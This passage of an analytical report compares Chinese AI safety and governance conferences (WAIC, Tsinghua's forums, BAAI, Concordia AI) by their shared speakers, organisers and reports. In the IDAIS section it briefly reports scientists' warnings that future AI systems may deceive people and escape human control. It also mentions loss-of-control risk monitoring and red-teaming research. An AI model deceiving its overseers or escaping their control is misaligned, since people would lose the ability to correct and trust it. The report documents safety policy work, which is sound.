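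Concordia AI also tests models itself. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the first version of its monitoring platform tracked models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, and its results showed that risk had risen sharply over the previous year. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

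Concordia AI launched version 2.0 at WAIC on 19 July 2026. The following month it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of the rise could come from new tests, if version 2.0 added any. Concordia AI is the only one of the five organisers that quantifies severe risks and updates the figures.

Concordia AI also produced the count of WAIC forums and much of the English-language commentary on Chinese AI safety. Its staff know the field well, but they clearly have a stake in it. A reader who relied on them alone would probably think severe risks were more prominent at WAIC than most visitors noticed.

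### Open source and research in Beijing

The Zhongguancun Forum's AI day, on 27 March 2026, was mainly about industry. Its central session was on open-source AI, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *'AI Theme Day' Starts as Part of 2026 ZGC Forum Annual Conference* (2026). The organisers announced a new version of FlagOS, an open-source project, and inaugurated a city AI association and an open-source alliance. The city's report names two of the six parallel sessions that followed. One was on investment and value creation, and in the other a developer was to unveil what it called the world's first general intelligent agent. In the evening there was a hackathon for 300 young programmers.

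Neither of the named sessions was about safety. The other four might have been, but the city would presumably have mentioned them if it wanted to advertise its work on safety. The choice of open source as the main subject is more revealing, because three of the events approached it differently. The Beijing event treated it as a way to build an industry. The 2026 WAIC statement describes it as a way to spread AI to poorer countries, and adds that this should be done responsibly. Concordia AI's forum discussed open weights as a safety question, because a developer can't recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

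AI safety was a topic at BAAI's June 2026 conference, but CGTN (2026), the international arm of China's state broadcaster, lists it last of four, after world models, agents and robotics. BAAI unveiled a world model of its own at the conference, a system that learns to predict how physical surroundings behave. Nearly all of CGTN's report is about that model and the robots it might control. A reporter will naturally prefer a robot demonstration to a talk on testing methods, so the order of the list is only weak evidence of how much time each topic had.

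The institute's research is a better guide. In May 2026, a month before the conference, BAAI and a group of Chinese universities and state institutes released FlagSafe, a platform that brings together several projects on the safety of large models. Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) describes three lines of work: attacking models to find their weaknesses, defending them, and studying what happens inside them. BAAI is also a founding member of CnAISDA. Its researchers appear to treat safety as a technical property of a model that they can measure and improve alongside its other abilities. This work could help with both severe risks and security, but it has little to do with the jobs, schools and languages that took up most of the panels in Melbourne.

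## Speakers, organisers and reports that the events share

Two events may share a speaker, an organiser or a report, and these connections differ in strength. A speaker may not know who else is on the programme, or may only send a video. Organisations that host a meeting together have to agree on its subject and guest list. An institute that launches one report at two events presents the same text to both audiences, though they may not read it.

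### People who appear at more than one event

The table below covers 2024 to 2026 and comes mostly from the organisers' own agendas and summaries. The Melbourne entries come from Tsinghua I-AIIG's agenda, and the entries for WAIC's main programme in 2025 come from Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. Tsinghua's WAIC session and Concordia AI's forum have their own columns because Tsinghua and Concordia AI chose the speakers for them.

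| Speaker | Tsinghua forum | Tsinghua's WAIC session | WAIC's main forum and plenaries | Concordia AI's forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan, dean of I-AIIG | 2025 | 2025, 2026 | 2025 | 2024, 2026 |
| Yang Bin, vice-chair of Tsinghua's University Council | 2025, 2026 | 2026 | – | – |
| Liang Zheng, vice-dean of I-AIIG | 2025 | 2025, 2026 | – | – |
| Zhu Xufeng, dean of Tsinghua's public policy school | 2025 | 2026 | – | – |
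| Tshilidzi Marwala, head of the United Nations University | 2025 | 2025 (video) | – | – |
| Cyrus Hodes, technology investor | 2025 | 2025 | – | – |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley computer scientist | 2025 | – | 2025 | – |
| Harry Shum, chairman of HKUST's council | 2026 | – | 2025 | – |
| Craig Mundie, former Microsoft executive | – | 2025 | 2025 | – |
| Yoshua Bengio, Canadian Turing Award winner | – | – | 2025, 2026 (video) | 2024, 2026 |
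| Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory | – | – | 2025, 2026 | 2024, 2026 |

Someone marked with a dash may still have attended, because the press reports on Hong Kong name only a few speakers and organisers' summaries also leave people out.

Xue is the only person with an entry in every column. His own institute runs the events in two of them. His place in the 2025 CnAISDA plenary and his two appearances at Concordia AI's forum are better evidence of a connection than his appearances at those events, because other organisations invited him.

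The Melbourne agenda is complete enough to count. It lists 46 people, at least seven of whom also spoke at WAIC, or at a forum inside it, in 2025 or 2026. Four of the seven work for Tsinghua. Marwala and Hodes don't, but they were on the programme of Tsinghua's own WAIC session. Russell is the only one of the seven who is from outside Tsinghua and was also picked by a different organiser.

Even if all eleven people in the table had attended WAIC 2026, they would have been less than 1% of the experts there. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) gives the total as 1,568, including 432 foreign guest speakers.

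Neither of the two Beijing conferences adds a name to the list of shared speakers. Whitfield Diffie and Andrew Barto, who gave the keynotes at BAAI in June 2026, do not appear on the other programmes. This is weak evidence that the events draw on separate speakers, because it comes from press releases rather than full speaker lists, and a Tsinghua professor could easily have spoken at one of BAAI's technical sessions. Concordia AI took part in safety sessions at earlier BAAI conferences, so BAAI may once have had closer ties to the other events. The clearest current connection is that BAAI, Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory are all founding members of CnAISDA.

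### What they said in different places

A conference's emphasis depends on the organisers' choice of theme if speakers change their message to suit the host, but more on whom the organisers invite if speakers say much the same thing everywhere.

Russell's remarks in Melbourne seem to reflect his own concerns more than the forum's theme of inclusive AI. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG, he warned that current models are "increasingly unpredictable and difficult to verify", and that deploying systems nobody fully understands could cause accidents on the scale of Chernobyl. He gave governments three options: regulate AI as they do other products, oversee high-risk systems as strictly as medicines and nuclear power, or require a fundamental redesign that would let people verify an AI system's objectives. Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne, who also spoke at the event, urged attention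 to "real and present risks" such as young people's mental health and disruption to jobs.

Russell was on a panel at WAIC's main forum in Shanghai four months earlier, but Concordia AI quotes none of his remarks, so a direct comparison with what he said there isn't possible.

At Concordia AI's forum in 2024, Bengio presented an international scientific report on AI safety. According to Concordia AI, he said that existing technical methods fell short and called for risk thresholds and early warnings. Two years later he spoke twice at WAIC within three days. *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* (Long and Wang, 2026) reports that on 17 July, in a video message to the science plenary, which the science ministry backed, he asked countries to treat the misuse of AI as a security threat to all of humanity. On 19 July, at the forum run by Concordia AI, an NGO, he said that safeguards might not improve as fast as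 AI's abilities, according to *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (Guan, 2026). He expressed the same worry at both events, but made his appeal to governments at the ministry-backed one.

Zhou's talks varied more in subject. He closed Concordia AI's 2024 forum by warning about malicious use and loss of control, and by presenting his "45-degree law", the idea that safety should improve in step with capability. Long and Wang report that his keynote at the 2026 science plenary was mainly about why AI had advanced faster in programming than in scientific research. The programme also included a discussion of safety, which others led.

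Shum and Yang spoke more as representatives of their institutions. In a conversation with former Google chief Eric Schmidt at WAIC 2025, Shum called for China and the United States to cooperate on basic research and hold regular talks. In Hong Kong, as the host university's chairman, he promoted the city as a place for such talks. In both Melbourne and Shanghai, Yang described Tsinghua's work on AI research, teaching and governance.

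#### Xue Lan's message

Xue's main argument has changed little. At Concordia AI's forum in 2024, he said that geopolitical rivalry and the speed of technical progress were making AI harder to govern. He proposed more investment in safety research, self-regulation by industry, closer contact between technical experts in different countries, and "agile governance", meaning rules that officials revise often as the technology changes. In a conversation with the president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, he also said that China wanted to be included in global discussions on safety.

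A year later he launched a report called *From Consensus to Action* at Tsinghua's WAIC session. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Forum on "Global Development and Governance of Artificial Intelligence"* (2025) lists the report's priorities, which include agile governance, "security zones" where major powers could cooperate, and more inclusive international networks. This summary repeats his earlier themes of agile governance and cooperation, but doesn't mention the spending on safety research he had asked for in front of Concordia AI's audience.

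In July 2026 Xue told Tsinghua's session that the main question was no longer whether to govern AI but how. That evening he spoke at another organiser's closed-door safety meeting, on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. One of the other speakers covered safety benchmarks. Xue discussed how to assess a country's AI capability, the subject of the report he had launched at Tsinghua's session that day.

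On this evidence, the choice of speaker affects what is said more than the theme does when the speaker is a scientist known for one argument, such as Russell or Bengio. An organiser can put severe risks on the programme by inviting Russell, whatever the event's theme. University leaders are less predictable. Xue is in between, because his basic position is stable but the setting seems to affect how much he says about safety. All these remarks come from summaries by organisers and reporters, who keep what suits their own event.

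### Meetings with several hosts

I-AIIG is the organiser that connects most of these events. It organised its session at WAIC on 18 July 2026 with the International AI Governance Association (IAGA) and a United Nations University project on ethical AI. The supporters included UNDP's China office, UNESCO's East Asia office and the United Nations University's Macau institute, all from organisations that had backed the Tsinghua forum in Hong Kong in 2023. Tsinghua seems to bring the same UN partners to both events.

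The programme began with speeches and a high-level dialogue, which Xue moderated. The launch of several reports followed, then the keynote by Alexander De Croo of UNDP and two roundtables. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG, De Croo argued that AI should be judged by whether it improves healthcare, schools and farming. One roundtable was about how international organisations, companies and charities could coordinate their rules. The other was about what China could contribute, with topics ranging from AI agents to energy use and connected cars.

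I-AIIG called the session its largest at WAIC so far, but it reported higher figures for its 2025 session, with more than 500 on-site registrations and nearly half a million livestream viewers. The claim looks doubtful, although registrations are not the same as attendance.

Zhu Xufeng launched Tsinghua's Agent Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0), a scheme for identifying new risks from AI agents, at the session. Its governance measures cover assessing what an agent can do, classifying threats and choosing a policy response. I-AIIG's summary contains no thresholds or worked examples, so it is hard to judge how demanding the framework would be in practice. IAGA and a subsidiary of China Merchants launched a safety rating for cars with AI, which is closer to ordinary product testing.

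Concordia AI held its forum on frontier and agentic safety the next morning. The two events covered nearly the same subject and Xue spoke at both, but their documents were separate. Yicai (2026), in *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布*, reports five releases at Concordia AI's forum, and neither Yicai nor Guan lists Tsinghua's framework among them.

#### The crisis workshop

Concordia AI and I-AIIG co-hosted a workshop alongside WAIC in 2025 on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. The other hosts were the Carnegie Endowment, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, and two groups from Oxford. Participants came from China, elsewhere in Asia, Europe, and North and South America, and worked for companies, universities, think tanks and international organisations.

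The workshop is stronger evidence of a relationship between the organisers than anything in the speaker table. Two of the five compared here chose a narrow, difficult subject and co-signed the invitation. The workshop's outcome is unclear. The hosts used the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not say who said it, and Concordia AI's account gives no conclusions. At its 2026 forum, Concordia AI released a draft report on emergency response to frontier AI risks. The workshop may have contributed to the report, or Concordia AI may just have stayed interested in the subject.

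#### The closed-door dialogue

CnAISDA organised the meeting on the evening of 18 July 2026. I-AIIG co-hosted it with the security centre that had helped with the crisis workshop, Andrew Yao's computer science institute at Tsinghua, and the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies. I-AIIG does not list Concordia AI as a co-host.

Yao argued that isolation would not make AI safe, and that countries needed open methods, shared standards and tests that others could reproduce. A researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model" for rating an organisation's or system's safety capability. The open discussion covered whether countries could recognise each other's standards and what role safety institutes should have. Members of WAIC delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India took part.

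Three of the four co-hosts belong to Tsinghua, so the list of hosts makes the meeting's backing look broader than it was. The list for the 2025 workshop can mislead in the same way, because two of its six hosts were Tsinghua centres.

Shanghai AI Laboratory is the main link between WAIC's official programme and Concordia AI. It helped organise WAIC's science plenary in 2025 and ran the 2026 plenary for WAIC's organising committee. It also wrote a risk management framework with Concordia AI, and the lab's director has spoken at Concordia AI's forum. Tsinghua's only comparable role in WAIC's official programme is through CnAISDA.

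### The World AI Capacity Index

The best example of a shared report is the World AI Capacity Index. Xue presented it as a consultation draft at Tsinghua's WAIC session in July 2026, and it appeared again at the Tsinghua forum in Hong Kong that December. I-AIIG organised both events, so the report reached two audiences through the same organiser.

The index defines AI capacity as a country's ability to turn computing power, data, talent and institutions into lasting economic and social value. It assesses six things:

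- knowledge creation
- technology diffusion, or how widely people and firms adopt AI
- value generation
- strategic governance
- regulatory capacity
- adaptive learning, which presumably means how well institutions adjust their approach.

The first three are about developing AI and the others are about governing it. Most indexes treat the two separately, but I-AIIG combines them on the view that a country needs both. It uses data from several sources on 92 countries. It found that AI development is ahead of governance in many of them, and that regulatory institutions and participation in international standards are unevenly spread.

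Combining the development and governance scores can hide the gap that worries I-AIIG, between powerful AI and weak rules. A country that scores 80 for development and 40 for governance has the same simple average as one that scores 60 for each. Separate scores would show the difference. I-AIIG's summary of the draft doesn't list the indicators or give the weights of the six parts, and these choices can greatly change a country's rank.

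This index is easy to confuse with the Global AI Innovation Index, which came out at WAIC the day before. A science ministry institute produces that index with Peking University, as Liu (2026) describes in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*. It covers 46 countries with 41 indicators, and ranks the United States first with 78.44 points and China second with 60.49. It mainly measures which countries lead in AI. Tsinghua's index covers twice as many countries and gives governance a much larger role, which makes it more useful to the developing countries that UNDP and WAICO want to help.

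The Shanghai and Hong Kong events were more than four months apart, leaving time for comments on the consultation draft. If I-AIIG published the comments it received and the changes it made, outsiders could see whether the two audiences had contributed anything.

It is harder to tell whether the events shared other reports. The Melbourne agenda has a slot for Xue to release a report but doesn't give its title. It may have been *From Consensus to Action*, which he had launched in Shanghai four months earlier, or a new report. Work "launched" at these events isn't always new. I-AIIG presented its series on uses of AI in China at WAIC in both 2025 and 2026, covering almost the same four sectors each time.

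### A smaller circle

Many of the same people also meet outside the conferences. Yao, Bengio, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. These are small meetings where scientists from China, North America and elsewhere agree on a joint statement. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings so far, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Russell as a signatory of the first three statements, and he also signed the London one.

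The Shanghai meeting took place on 22–25 July 2025, just before WAIC. Its statement warned of growing evidence that future systems may deceive people and escape their control. It asked developers of frontier AI to give safety assurances, called for international red lines on AI behaviour that outsiders could verify, and urged investment in systems that are safe by design. The signatories included Bengio, Yao, Xue, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse.

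Two days after the meeting ended, Xue launched his report on inclusive and equitable governance at Tsinghua's WAIC session. I-AIIG's summary of the report doesn't mention AI escaping human control, but he evidently takes that danger seriously enough to sign a public warning. His conference speeches alone would therefore give a misleading idea of his views.

The London statement of 2026 was more urgent and more specific. It warned that within a year, people with little technical skill would have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states have now, and that biological misuse would soon follow.

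A separate project in Singapore drew on the same group. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a steering committee of 14, half of whom are Bengio, Russell, Xue, Tse, Yao, Zhang and Zhou. Sören Mindermann, one of the two lead writers, spoke at WAIC's science plenary two months after the Singapore meeting. When statements from several places agree, it is partly because the same people helped write them, so they shouldn't count as independent opinions.

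#### Contact with officials

The overlap shows that these people know each other, have heard each other's arguments and have worked on some of the same texts, but not that they influence Chinese policy. WAIC's 2025 action plan, published within days of the Shanghai statement, left out loss of control.

A year later, the official language moved closer to the scientists'. Xi spoke of loss of control, and the 2026 Chair's Statement dealt with threats from frontier models to power grids and banks, about six weeks after Tsinghua reported the London declaration. The timing is consistent with the meetings having influenced officials, who also had plenty of other reasons to worry about cyberattacks. It would be evidence of influence if an official credited one of the meetings, or if a draft changed after one.

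The scientists have access to senior officials. Before WAIC 2025, Hinton and Yao, along with Schmidt and Mundie, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials. They discussed balancing development with safety, according to the official account, which doesn't specify which risks came up.
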